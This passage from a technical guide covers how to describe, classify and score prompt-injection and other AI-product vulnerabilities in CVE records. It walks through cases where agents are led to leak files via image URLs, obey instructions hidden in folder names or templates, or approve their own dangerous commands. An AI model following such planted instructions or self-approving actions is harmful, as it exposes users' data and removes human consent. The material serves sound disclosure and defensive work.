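The record is also slightly inconsistent about which editions are affected. GitLab's description limits the flaw to its Enterprise Edition (EE), but the product field contains only "GitLab", and the standard product name beside it covers every edition. A scanner that relies on those fields would also alert users of the free edition.

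The date of the last update is easy to misread. It changed on 14 October because CISA added its container that day. GitLab's own container is still dated 13 October, so GitLab had not revised anything.

### Affected products and versions

Security tools depend most on the `affected` field. The CVE Program reports that participants at an October 2025 workshop described it as perhaps the most critical field and the most misunderstood. Rules 5.1.3 and 5.1.4 require a CNA to identify at least one product and mark at least one as affected or possibly affected ("unknown"). The CNA can identify a product by its supplier and product names, or by a package's name and the collection that developers download it from. It should list the fixed versions and resolve any "unknown" status within a reasonable time.

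A CNA can list single versions or ranges. A range has a starting version, an upper limit and a `versionType`, which specifies how software should compare version numbers. The upper limit is either `lessThan`, usually the first fixed version, or `lessThanOrEqual`, the last affected one. Under the CVE Program's published procedure, a tool should look for an entry that matches the installed version and use that entry's status, or the product's `defaultStatus` if no entry matches. For example, one GitLab record has three ranges, one of which marks versions from 19.1 up to, but not including, 19.2.8 as affected. GitLab 19.2.5 is in that range, so it is affected, while 19.2.8 is outside all three ranges and gets the default, "unaffected".

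A common mistake is to type a range into the field for a single version. CVE-2026-44717 concerns MCP Calculate Server, a small service that does calculations for AI agents. GitHub, the CNA, entered the version as "< 0.1.1". A person understands this as a range, but a tool that follows the published procedure reads it as the name of a single release. No release has that name, and because GitHub also set no default status, the tool reports "unknown" for every version, including the vulnerable ones. Some tools may correct for the mistake, but a CNA can't count on that.

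The default status can also make a fixed version look vulnerable. For MoviePilot, a media program with an AI agent, the security company VulnCheck listed versions up to 3.1.5 as affected and also set the default to "affected". This is prudent when nobody knows of a fix, but the first fixed release will count as vulnerable until VulnCheck edits the record. Rule 4.5.3.1 recommends such an edit when a fix becomes available.

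Spelling also affects whether people can find a record. In its record for Context7, a service that supplies coding agents with documentation, VulnCheck misspelled the supplier's name, Upstash, as "Uptash", so a search of that field for the correct name misses the record.

Sometimes a version range does not fit the flaw. CVE-2026-44246 concerns nnU-Net, a framework for analysing medical images. The project used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions to the agent in a report. The record lists nnU-Net versions before 2.4.1 as affected, but the agent runs in the project's GitHub repository, not on the computers of people who installed the framework. A hospital with an old version could therefore get an alert for a flaw that does not affect it, although anyone who copied the repository along with its automation might be at risk.

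Since version 5.2 of the record format, CNAs can identify products more exactly with package URLs, which identify open-source packages in a standard form and suit AI frameworks well. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0* explains that these URLs are optional and must leave out the version, which might otherwise conflict with the version field. CNAs can also name the affected components (`modules`), source files, functions and platforms. From an entry such as "document summaries" in `modules`, GitLab's customers would have known which feature was affected.

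### The description

Every record needs a prose description in English of no more than 4,096 characters. It must summarise the vulnerability, include any required information that has no place elsewhere, and agree with the other fields. The schema documentation suggests a sentence that gives the type of problem, the component, the product and version, who can attack, how, and with what result. A CNA may generate the description automatically from the other fields, which saves time but gives the reader no new information.

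The table shows two descriptions of the assistant that leaks files when it summarises a hostile document. The product name is fictional.

| Vague | Usable |
|---|---|
| Example Assistant has a prompt injection vulnerability that may allow an attacker to obtain information in some circumstances. | Example Assistant 3.0.0 through 3.4.1 does not reliably separate a document's text from the user's request, and it loads images in answers from any server. An attacker who gets a user to summarise a hostile document can make the assistant read the user's other files and send their contents to the attacker in an image's address. The user does not need to click on anything. |

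The vague description could fit almost any AI product. From the usable one, an administrator can learn which versions to look for, how the attack arrives and which of two features to switch off. The usable description also leaves out the text of the hostile document.

Published records vary just as widely. For CVE-2026-70331, Microsoft named the weakness type, the product (Edge for iOS) and the result ("spoofing over a network"), but didn't say what an attacker does or what the user sees. Microsoft also listed its Chromium-based Edge as affected without mentioning it in the description. HCL Software wrote that prompt injection in its AION product could lead to "unintended behavior or security impact under certain conditions", and titled the record as if it covered several vulnerabilities.

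The Eclipse Foundation wrote much better descriptions of two flaws in Theia, its framework for building code editors. In CVE-2026-44688, Theia's AI agent read the names of files and folders as part of its prompt, so an attacker could hide instructions in a folder name. In CVE-2026-46580, Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from any project that a user opened, so an attacker could replace the agent's instructions. Both flaws affect versions before 1.71.0 and could let an attacker leak data through images or run commands. Only the explanation of the cause distinguishes the two descriptions, which would have been identical in Microsoft's style. This is why rule 5.1.1 recommends enough detail to tell similar vulnerabilities apart.

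GCVE shows a score of 82 out of 100 for Microsoft's recent records and 63 for Eclipse's, so records can evidently score well without clear descriptions. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, who runs a scorecard site for CNAs, similarly argued at the workshop that a record is either complete or not, but its quality depends on what its users need.

Rule 5.2.4 forbids CNAs from crediting people, organisations or tools in the description. Rule 5.2.6 bars advertising and anything else that doesn't help identify the vulnerability. A security company that finds a flaw with its own AI scanner can't use the description to promote the scanner.

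### Problem type, metrics and references

A CNA must state the type or cause of the vulnerability and should use a CWE entry to do so. Since version 4.2.0 of the rules, a CNA that cannot yet determine the cause may publish without it, but must add it once it has enough information. Eclipse listed two weakness types for each Theia flaw, one for the way the prompt was built and one for trusting outside content. GitHub entered only "CWE-1427:" as the explanation in its two records, so readers have to look up the number.

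Scores go in the `metrics` field, which is optional. A CNA can give scores under several versions of CVSS and attach each score to a particular scenario. According to Gamblin, more than 85% of CNAs provide full scores and weakness types, but they provide software identifiers and links to patches less often.

Every record needs at least one public reference other than the record itself. The referenced page must be published before the record or at the same time, because under rule 5.3.1 a CVE Record must not be the only place where a vulnerability is first disclosed publicly. The page must be about the specific vulnerability and contain enough information to support the record, so a link to the supplier's home page is not enough. It should not require a login. If there are several references, the CNA must include the most freely available one.

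VulnCheck's record for Context7 shows why more than one reference is useful. It labels a LinkedIn post as the supplier's advisory, but LinkedIn often asks visitors to log in. VulnCheck also linked to the finder's blog and to its own advisory, so readers don't depend on the post. Labels such as "patch", "exploit" and "vendor-advisory" let tools identify what each link leads to. GitLab did not label its two links, so tools can't identify the one that leads to the release with the fix.

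References also disappear over time. Under Rule 5.3.2, CNAs should consider long-term availability, for instance by submitting pages to the Internet Archive. In late 2025, volunteers were testing an archive for the pages that CVE Records cite.

### Credits, solutions and tags

CNAs can thank people in the optional `credits` field. Each credit can have a role, such as finder, coordinator or developer of the fix. One of the roles is "tool", so a CNA can credit an AI system that found the vulnerability without presenting it as a person. Researchers should tell the CNA how they want their names to appear, or that they prefer to remain anonymous.

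The `solutions` field is for permanent remedies and `workarounds` is for temporary measures. Of ten records for CWE-1427 that GCVE lists from May to October 2026, only GitLab's has a `solutions` entry, and none has a `workarounds` entry. Amazon and GitHub put the fixed version in the description, which people can read but software that collects remedies from the `solutions` field will miss. Workarounds matter more for AI products than these records suggest, because administrators can often disconnect a tool or require approval for an action long before the supplier has a complete fix.

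Tags mark special circumstances, and GitLab used none. A CNA must tag a record "unsupported-when-assigned" if it covers only products that no longer receive fixes, and "disputed", with an explanation, if someone contests it. A third tag marks vulnerabilities that exist only in hosted services.

### The hostile document as a fictional record

Rule 5.4 reserves IDs that begin with CVE-1900- for examples and tests. CVE Services does not support them, so nobody can publish one by accident. The record below assumes that customers install Example Assistant on their own computers and that it sends requests to a model on another company's servers. The description is the usable one from the table above. In a real record, the reference would need a full web address.

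```json
{
  "dataType": "CVE_RECORD",
  "dataVersion": "5.2",
  "cveMetadata": {
    "cveId": "CVE-1900-10427",
    "assignerOrgId": "00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000000",
    "state": "PUBLISHED"
  },
  "containers": {
    "cna": {
      "providerMetadata": {
        "orgId": "00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000000"
      },
      "title": "Example Assistant leaks files through image addresses",
      "affected": [
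        {
          "vendor": "Example Office Software",
          "product": "Example Assistant",
          "modules": ["Document summaries", "Image display"],
          "versions": [
            {
              "version": "3.0.0",
              "lessThan": "3.4.2",
              "versionType": "semver",
              "status": "affected"
            }
          ],
          "defaultStatus": "unaffected"
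        }
      ],
      "descriptions": [
        { "lang": "en", "value": "USABLE DESCRIPTION FROM THE TABLE" }
      ],
      "problemTypes": [
        {
          "descriptions": [
            {
              "lang": "en",
              "type": "CWE",
              "cweId": "CWE-1427",
              "description": "Document text can act as instructions"
            }
          ]
        }
      ],
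      "configurations": [
        {
          "lang": "en",
          "value": "File access and image loading are on (both are defaults)."
        }
      ],
      "workarounds": [
        { "lang": "en", "value": "Turn off image loading in answers." }
      ],
      "solutions": [
        {
          "lang": "en",
          "value": "Install 3.4.2, which blocks images from outside servers."
        }
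      ],
      "exploits": [
        {
          "lang": "en",
          "value": "Worked in 14 of 20 tests on 3.4.1 on 14 September 2026."
        }
      ],
      "credits": [
        { "lang": "en", "type": "finder", "value": "A. Researcher" }
      ],
      "references": [
        { "url": "ADDRESS OF ADVISORY", "tags": ["vendor-advisory"] }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The record has no score because `metrics` is optional, although customers would want one. It treats the leak as one vulnerability because the attack needs both of the errors that contribute to it. Rule 4.1.10 recommends this for interdependent conditions. Another CNA might argue that the supplier can fix each error separately. When the count might be unclear, as it is here, rule 4.1.14 recommends explaining it in the description or a reference.

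Version 3.4.2 fixes this leak by blocking images from outside servers. The model may still follow hidden instructions in a document, but it can no longer use an image to send out what it finds. The supplier can therefore mark 3.4.2 as unaffected without claiming to have solved prompt injection. If the same instructions could make the assistant send the data by email, the supplier would have to decide whether that route needs a second CVE ID.

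Many CNAs fill in records with Vulnogram, a browser-based editor. The CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025) warns that the editor sets the CVSS fields to their maximum by default, so a CNA that forgets to change or delete them publishes a score of 10.0. It also warns that the button for posting publishes the record immediately, without asking for confirmation, even if the "Public at" field contains a future date. The guide suggests keeping an invalid ID in the draft, such as one ending in "donotpublishyet", until the embargo is over. An update replaces everything the CNA published before, so the CNA should load the current record before editing. The program refreshes its public download about every seven minutes, so mistakes spread quickly.

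### Evidence for the private report

The supplier needs more evidence than the public does, because it has to reproduce the attack before it can fix the flaw. The researcher who found the leak should send the supplier:

- the hostile document itself, including the hidden text, and the exact request that the user typed
- the version of the assistant, the name of the model if known, and the time of each attempt with its time zone
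- the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives its model), if the researcher wrote it or managed to extract it
- the connected tools, the files that the assistant could open, and the settings for approval and image loading
- the number of attempts and successes, including the failures
- server logs that show the test contract arriving, and any request numbers that the supplier can look up in its own logs
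- variations that worked or failed, which help the supplier to avoid a fix that blocks only one wording

The contract should be invented and kept in a test account. If the researcher accidentally finds a real person's data, they should describe the kind of data in the report without including a copy.

The rules neither require nor forbid putting any of this in the public record, and one of the pages VulnCheck linked to for Context7 is labeled "exploit". Whether to publish a working attack is a question of disclosure policy, but hidden text is so easy to copy that there is a good case for waiting until most customers have updated. The public reference still has to support the record, so the supplier's advisory should explain the cause and the result even if it leaves out the attack's wording.

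### Models that change without a version number

The version field relies on a product staying the same until its version number changes. This doesn't hold for Example Assistant, because its model runs elsewhere. If the supplier replaces the model, version 3.4.1 may become easier or harder to attack even though nothing changes on the customer's computer. The mitigation advice for CWE-1427 is to retest whenever an application uses a new model or the model's weights are updated.

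If the flaw is in the model itself, its supplier could give a range of dates, because rule 5.1.3 allows dates as identifying information. The schema would accept "date" as the `versionType`, since that field takes any text of up to 128 characters. But tools may not be able to compare these values, and customers may be unable to find out which model answered them on a given day.

If the flaw depends on a combination of application and model, listing the model as a second affected product would suggest that it is vulnerable in every application. The optional `cpeApplicability` field can express combinations of products, but only for products with a standard name in the NVD's format, which a hosted model may not have. A CNA can't add a "model" field under `affected`, because version 5.2 forbids custom fields there. It can add one elsewhere in its container if the name begins with `x_`, but other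 organisations' tools will probably ignore it. The most practical option is to use `configurations` to state in plain words which model the CNA tested and when.

### System prompts and connected tools

Two companies can install the same version of an assistant and face very different risks. One may let it read every contract the company holds, while the other lets it see only the document on the screen. A company may also write its own system prompt, which can make an attack easier or harder.

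A CNA can use `configurations` to describe the settings an attack requires, and the scenarios in `metrics` to give a higher score for an assistant with access to files than for one without. CNAs rarely use either field this way. In GCVE's ten records, every score with a named scenario uses only the general one, and no CNA filled in `configurations`, where GitLab could have put its "certain conditions".

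The size of the schema may be part of the reason. Panellists at the 2025 workshop estimated that about three-quarters of the records they discussed used less than a quarter of it. Participants asked for better guidance on what belongs in each field.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

The schema has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The fictional record gives the success rate in a sentence under `exploits`. A CNA could also define its own metric under `metrics`, but tools would need special code to read it. In either field, the success rate means little without the version, the date and the number of attempts.

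The same uncertainty affects claims that a flaw is fixed. Suppose the supplier had retrained the model instead of blocking images, and the researcher's next 20 attempts had all failed. At the usual 95% confidence level, the attack could still work up to 14% of the time. It takes about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. The advice for CWE-1427 is to run the same test several times, but that is too few to rule out an attack that rarely works.

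A CNA also has to choose between "affected", "unaffected" and "unknown", and there is no status for a partial fix. If retraining cut the success rate from 70% to 2%, an attacker who sent 100 hostile documents would still have an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. The accurate status would be "affected", even though the update is well worth installing. The CNA could recommend the update in `workarounds` and keep `solutions` for a change that closes the leak. If the CNA has already announced a fix, rule 4.2.8 lets it treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability or keep the existing ID.

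Anyone can ask the Quality Working Group to add a field for models or success rates. Chris Coffin of MITRE presented plans for version 6.0 at the workshop. They included official support for SSVC, stricter checks on incoming records and the removal of parts that CNAs do not use, but nothing specific to AI. Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security, one of the panellists, suggested removing `taxonomyMappings`, a field that AI records might use. It lets a CNA link a vulnerability to a catalogue of attack techniques, such as MITRE's ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems.

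## Stating the cause and scoring the severity

Customers use the CVSS scores in CVE Records to decide what to fix first, and researchers use the CWE entries to find out which mistakes developers keep making. Both depend on the judgement of a CNA, which has a lot of discretion when it assesses AI flaws.

### Choosing a CWE entry

"Prompt injection" names an attack, whereas a CWE entry should name the mistake that lets an attack work. In its April 2026 list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, MITRE concedes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to tell from the weaknesses they exploit. One practical test is to ask what the supplier has to change. If the fix is to add a permission check, the cause is a missing permission check, even if the attacker got in through a prompt.

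Of the 17 weaknesses on the list, four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are older entries that are often found in AI products. Three of the four matter most to CNAs. The fourth, CWE-1434, covers settings that make a model's output too erratic.

CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the data from the developer's instructions. MITRE classes it as a kind of command injection (CWE-77). According to the entry's mapping notes, which GCVE reproduces, CNAs should make sure the error occurs "during prompt generation". A different entry might fit better if the main problem is a secret accidentally included in the prompt, a third-party source the product should not have trusted, or a jailbreak.

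The remark about third-party sources applies to every attack that hides instructions in a document. The leaking assistant has to read a stranger's document to summarise it, so it can't refuse the source. The flaw is that it mixes the document with the user's request, which CWE-1427 describes. Theia, by contrast, should not have taken prompt templates from a stranger's project at all, so CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source, describes the cause better.

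MITRE discourages CNAs from using CWE-1426, which covers products that don't properly check a model's output, such as an agent that runs whatever command the model writes. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* explains that people often misinterpret the entry and that MITRE may still change it substantially. MITRE suggests code injection (CWE-94) when a product executes the output as code, CWE-116 when a product should have escaped the output, and CWE-77 for most prompt injection. The advice to use CWE-77 is older than CWE-1427, which MITRE added four months after CWE-1426, so the more specific CWE-1427 is now usually the better choice for prompt injection.

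GCVE's page of the same name lists three records that use CWE-1426 anyway, all from 2025. One concerns Mattermost, a workplace chat program whose AI plugin failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel. Nothing in the description involves a model's output. CWE-862, which covers missing authorisation checks, would have been much more informative for other developers.

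CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that an attacker can fool with a specially made input, such as an altered road sign. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, the entry appears in a record for Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, which a local attacker could trick into accepting the wrong person. CNAs may use CWE-1039 only after a careful review, because it is very broad and has no narrower entries below it. MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* also mentions jailbreaks, which it treats as the same as prompt injection. If a CNA does assign an ID for a jailbreak, CWE-1039 may therefore be the closest match, though not a very precise one.

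The table matches some common mistakes with the entries that seem to fit them best.

| Mistake | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing outside text with instructions | CWE-1427 | The leaking assistant |
| Taking instructions from an untrusted source | CWE-829 | Theia's prompt templates |
| Building a system command from model output | CWE-78 (a form of command injection) | An agent that inserts a file name written by the model into a command |
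| Running model output as program code | CWE-94 | A chart tool that executes code written by the model |
| Loading data in a format that can run code | CWE-502 (unsafe deserialization) | PyTorch's model files |
| Giving an agent more access than its task needs | CWE-250 | A summariser that can delete files |
| Not checking whether a user may see the data | CWE-862 | A customer-service bot that can read every order |
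| Accepting a forged input as genuine | CWE-1039 | Windows Hello |

Two recent records show how easily CWE-1427 can hide an older kind of mistake. CVE-2026-78379 concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. One of its tools normally asks a person for consent before running Python code. A crafted prompt could get the model to call this tool through another one, which passed along an option that turned off the consent request. In CVE-2026-77931, MoviePilot's agent could mark its own dangerous command as confirmed. Both products let the model approve an action that somebody else was supposed to approve. The CNAs, Amazon and VulnCheck, listed only CWE-1427, although better prompts would not repair either design and CWE-862 arguably fits both.

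A CNA can list several CWE entries, as Amazon did in November when it listed both CWE-78 and CWE-1427 for Kiro Web, its online coding environment. This seems the best approach when both the prompt and the code behind it need fixing.

Some errors are simpler. In December 2026, IBM filed a flaw in its IBM i operating system under CWE-1427, although the flaw involves a program library and no language model. IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for their libraries in unsafe places. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes more common mistakes, including choosing an entry that is too broad or choosing one for the impact instead of the cause. In October, MITRE released CWE 5.0, which can record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises, but the mapping notes for CWE-1427 are unchanged.

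### How GitLab's flaw gets a score of 7.3

CVSS turns a set of ratings, called a vector, into a number. In GitLab's vector for CVE-2026-96893, the first four ratings (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R) describe how hard the attack is, and the last four (S:U/C:H/I:H/A:N) describe the damage. The table gives the weight of each possible rating in CVSS 3.1.

| Metric | Weights | GitLab's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 | Network, 0.85 |
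| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 | Low, 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85; required 0.62 | Required, 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 | High, 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 | None, 0 |

The remaining metric, scope (S), has no weight of its own. It records whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw to something under separate security control. GitLab rated the scope "unchanged", for which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* prescribes this calculation:

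```
ISS            = 1 - (1 - C) × (1 - I) × (1 - A)
Impact         = 6.42 × ISS
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score     = Roundup(minimum of (Impact + Exploitability) and 10)
```

ISS is the impact sub-score, which combines the three kinds of damage so that a second loss adds less than the first. For GitLab, the steps are:

```
ISS            = 1 - 0.44 × 0.44 × 1               = 0.8064
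Impact         = 6.42 × 0.8064                     = 5.18
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62  = 2.07
Sum                                                = 7.245
Base score                                         = 7.3
```

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the result is 7.3, not 7.2. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high", and scores of 9.0 or higher count as "critical". If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

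A changed scope raises the score. Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and CVSS multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before capping it at 10. For the leaking assistant, a plausible vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, which gives 6.5, or "medium". A CNA that considered the user's files to be controlled separately from the assistant would mark the scope as changed and get 7.4, or "high". People could reasonably disagree about the scope, since an assistant's main purpose is often to access other systems.

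### Amazon's two scores

Amazon scored the Strands flaw 8.1 ("high") under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.2 ("critical") under version 4.0. A company that fixes critical vulnerabilities first might treat it differently depending on which score its software displays.

The difference comes mostly from how the two versions treat obstacles to an attack. Version 3.1 has one metric for them, attack complexity, which Amazon rated high. A low rating would have given a score of 9.8, so the high rating takes off 1.7 points. Version 4.0 splits obstacles between two metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, defines attack complexity as covering defences that the attacker has to evade, and adds a metric, attack requirements, for conditions in the target's setup. Amazon rated the complexity low and the requirements "present", which takes off only 0.1.

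Version 4.0 sorts vectors into 270 groups, gives each group a score based on experts' comparisons, and then adjusts the score for each vector within its group, instead of using a simple formula like the one above. It also replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems.

The CVSS version can change which of two flaws ranks as more severe. MoviePilot's flaw scores higher than Amazon's under version 3.1 (8.8 against 8.1) but lower under version 4.0 (8.7 against 9.2).

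### Does the user take part?

In version 3.1, user interaction is "required" if a person other than the attacker has to do something before the attack can succeed. An agent's own actions don't count because it is not a person. Version 4.0 splits "required" into "passive", for ordinary use of the product, and "active", for deliberate steps such as dismissing a warning. The table compares the ratings in four records that GCVE republishes.

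| Product | How the attack arrives | User interaction | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A logged-in user inserts text into an agent's instructions | Required | 7.3 | Not given |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | A crafted prompt | None | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| MoviePilot | A web page, search result or torrent description that the agent reads | Required; passive in 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Amazon Kiro Web | Content that the agent repeats to the user | Required; active in 4.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

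The attacks differ in whether someone besides the attacker must take part. GitLab's flaw could make commands run under other people's names, so another user probably had to start a conversation with the agent. MoviePilot's attacker must wait until the agent reads the hostile page, presumably because an administrator asked it something. Amazon mentions only a crafted prompt in its description of the Strands flaw. If a company connects Strands to a public chatbot, the attacker can type that prompt without anyone else's involvement.

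But the same Strands tools could also power an agent that reads web pages for an employee. The attack would then resemble the one on MoviePilot and require user interaction, which would lower Amazon's CVSS v3.1 score from 8.1 to 7.5. Conversely, if someone set up MoviePilot's agent to check web pages overnight without being asked, the right rating for user interaction would be "none", and the score would rise from 8.8 to 9.8. Neither scorer stated in the record which situation they had in mind. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst case across different installations, which supports Amazon's choice and makes VulnCheck's score for MoviePilot look a little low.

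The ratings therefore reflect both the attacks and the scorers. Kiro Web provides clearer evidence of inconsistency, because Amazon scored both that flaw and the one in Strands. The Kiro attack worked only with certain models, and Amazon rated its attack requirements "present" in CVSS 4.0, as it had for Strands. But in CVSS 3.1, Amazon rated the attack complexity low for Kiro and high for Strands. If it had rated Kiro's complexity high too, Kiro's 3.1 score would have been 7.5 instead of 8.8. Amazon may have had a good reason for the difference, but the record doesn't include it.

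Scorers disagree about conventional vulnerabilities as well. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who rated some metrics inconsistently even for widespread types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% rated the severity of the same vulnerabilities differently than they had the first time. The study did not cover prompt injection, so it can't show whether AI flaws are scored less consistently, but it does suggest that a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

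### Success rates, permissions and harm outside the computer

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. In version 3.1, low attack complexity means that the attacker can expect repeatable success. The fictional attack on the leaking assistant worked in 14 of 20 tests, which may or may not be repeatable enough. The only options are low, which gives a score of 6.5, and high, which gives 5.3. Low seems right here, because the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and may succeed with the next document. By the same reasoning, though, an attack that works 2% of the time could also be rated low, and an update that cut the success rate from 70% to 2% would leave the score unchanged.

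Version 4.0 handles this slightly better, though its attack requirements metric still has only two values. The value is "present" when the attacker may have to try several times because of conditions outside their control, and a model's randomness could count as such a condition.

An agent's permissions matter even more. MITRE's page for CWE-1427 describes the weakness's consequences as "entirely contextual", with examples that range from offensive text to an attacker running code. The CNA can't know what each customer has connected to the product. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, by the FIRST group that maintains CVSS, says that the base score is a worst case that ignores the individual system and that customers should adjust it to their own circumstances.

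The adjustment can be large. A company whose assistant can open only a few unimportant files could lower the confidentiality impact to "low", which lowers the score from 6.5 to 4.3. If another company's assistant can edit contracts as well as read them, hidden instructions could alter a contract, so a high integrity impact is appropriate and the score rises to 8.1. But each company needs to know what its assistant can reach to adjust the score, and the CVE Record can't provide that information.

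CVSS mostly doesn't measure harm outside the computer system. If hidden instructions make a hospital's assistant cancel an appointment, the score reflects the altered calendar but not the missed treatment. Version 4.0 has an optional safety metric for possible injuries, but the value a supplier enters doesn't affect the score, and neither Amazon nor VulnCheck entered one for the Strands and MoviePilot flaws. A customer can include safety in its own adjusted score. CVSS has no metric for money lost through a fraudulent payment.

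### SSVC and scoring schemes for AI

SSVC produces a decision, such as to wait for the next regular update or to act immediately, instead of a numerical score. CISA answers three questions about a vulnerability: whether attackers are exploiting it or a working example is public, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. An organisation then assesses how important the product is to its work and how much an attack could harm people's well-being, which covers some of what CVSS leaves out. CISA's entries in the records use SSVC version 2.0.3.

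GitLab's and Amazon's flaws have identical SSVC ratings: no known exploitation, not automatable and total impact. This avoids an argument over the difference between 7.3 and 8.1, but SSVC still depends on judgement. CISA rated the impact of the Context7 flaw as total, presumably because a hijacked coding agent could steal passwords and delete files. But it rated the impact as partial for a flaw in Vikunja, a task manager whose project titles could make a coding agent run commands. It is also hard to decide whether hidden-text attacks are automatable, because an attacker can easily email a hostile document to thousands of people, but each attack has to wait until someone asks for a summary.

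The CVE Program recommends that AI companies in its pilot have their models attempt an SSVC analysis where practical, to help customers cope with large numbers of new records. It also advises the companies to record the configurations and other conditions that an attack requires. Recording these conditions may be more useful for AI flaws, since customers could check a rating against them.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web application security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in March 2026. According to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, it starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors that make an agent more dangerous, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. Like CVSS, it produces a score from 0 to 10.

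Westcott (2026) argues in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that methods based on CVE were not built for agents, which supports the case for such schemes. AIVSS addresses the problem of permissions, but a CNA that doesn't know how a customer has set up an agent can't rate the agent's independence or tools any better than before. It therefore makes more sense for customers to score their own agents with AIVSS than for CNAs to put an AIVSS score in a CVE Record. The extra factors in AIVSS also give scorers more to disagree about.

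Microsoft rates reports about its products using its own severity classification for AI systems. It assigns levels such as "important" and "critical" instead of a number, and it treats attacks that manipulate a model's responses separately from those that alter the model or extract private information from it. Microsoft rates a prompt injection that exposes another user's data as more severe if the victim doesn't have to do anything. It would face the same difficulty as a CVSS scorer in rating the leaking assistant, because the user never clicks on a link but does ask for the summary.

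## From private report to public record: steps and deadlines

The researcher who made Example Assistant leak a contract has a working attack that the supplier, Example Office Software, doesn't yet know about. Several kinds of deadline can now apply. The CVE Program limits how long a CNA may take to assign an ID or publish a record, and researchers and coordinators set embargoes in their own policies. Since September 2026, European law has also required suppliers to tell the authorities quickly when attackers are using a vulnerability.

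### Discovery and first contact

Before testing anything, the researcher should read the supplier's vulnerability disclosure policy, which lists what outsiders may test and where to send reports. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA advises suppliers to allow a wide range of tests but to limit researchers to the least exploitation that confirms the vulnerability. A supplier might forbid activities such as copying data and social engineering (tricking people). Sending the hostile document to a stranger could involve both, so the researcher should send it from one of their own accounts to another. Anthropic's bug bounty terms, for instance, forbid attacks that compromise anyone else's account.

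In the fictional example, the researcher runs the tests on 14 September 2026 and the next day sends the supplier the document, the settings and the results of all 20 attempts. CISA recommends that suppliers put their contact details in `security.txt`, a standard website file that both people and programs can read. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

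A researcher who can't find a contact, or gets no answer, can ask a coordinator to step in. The best-known one is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre first checks the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to reach the supplier and starts planning publication 45 days after its first attempt. It passes on the researcher's name unless the researcher objects. Some researchers skip the coordinator, warn the unresponsive supplier and publish on their own.

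### Acknowledgement and reproduction

CISA suggests that suppliers acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic both aim for three, which in this case would mean by Friday 18 September. The acknowledgement only confirms that the report arrived. CISA also advises suppliers to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident.

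The supplier's engineers then try to repeat the attack. A malformed file that crashes a conventional program usually does so every time, but the hostile document worked in 14 of 20 tests. If the true success rate is 70%, the chance that three attempts all fail is just under 3%. If the rate is 10%, that chance is 73%, and the engineers would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The researcher should therefore tell the supplier both how to reproduce the attack and how many times to try.

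The model may also have changed since the researcher's tests. The supplier is better able to check this because its logs may show which model handled each request. If the attack still fails, the two sides could run it together on a call before either decides that the report is wrong.

Suppliers have good reason to be strict about evidence. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports it can't reproduce from the details given, and it may close theoretical reports written by AI. But if a real attack has a low success rate, an engineer who tries it twice will probably see it fail both times and be unable to tell it from a false report.

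If the supplier decides that no vulnerability exists and the flaw is still private, the researcher goes through the CVE Program's dispute procedure under rule 4.2.1.3. Since version 4.2.0 of the rules, if the supplier accepts the vulnerability but declines to assign an ID, the researcher can skip that procedure and ask a CNA of last resort to assign the ID and publish the record. A researcher who is also a CNA with a suitable scope can do both directly.

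### Reserving the ID and preparing a fix

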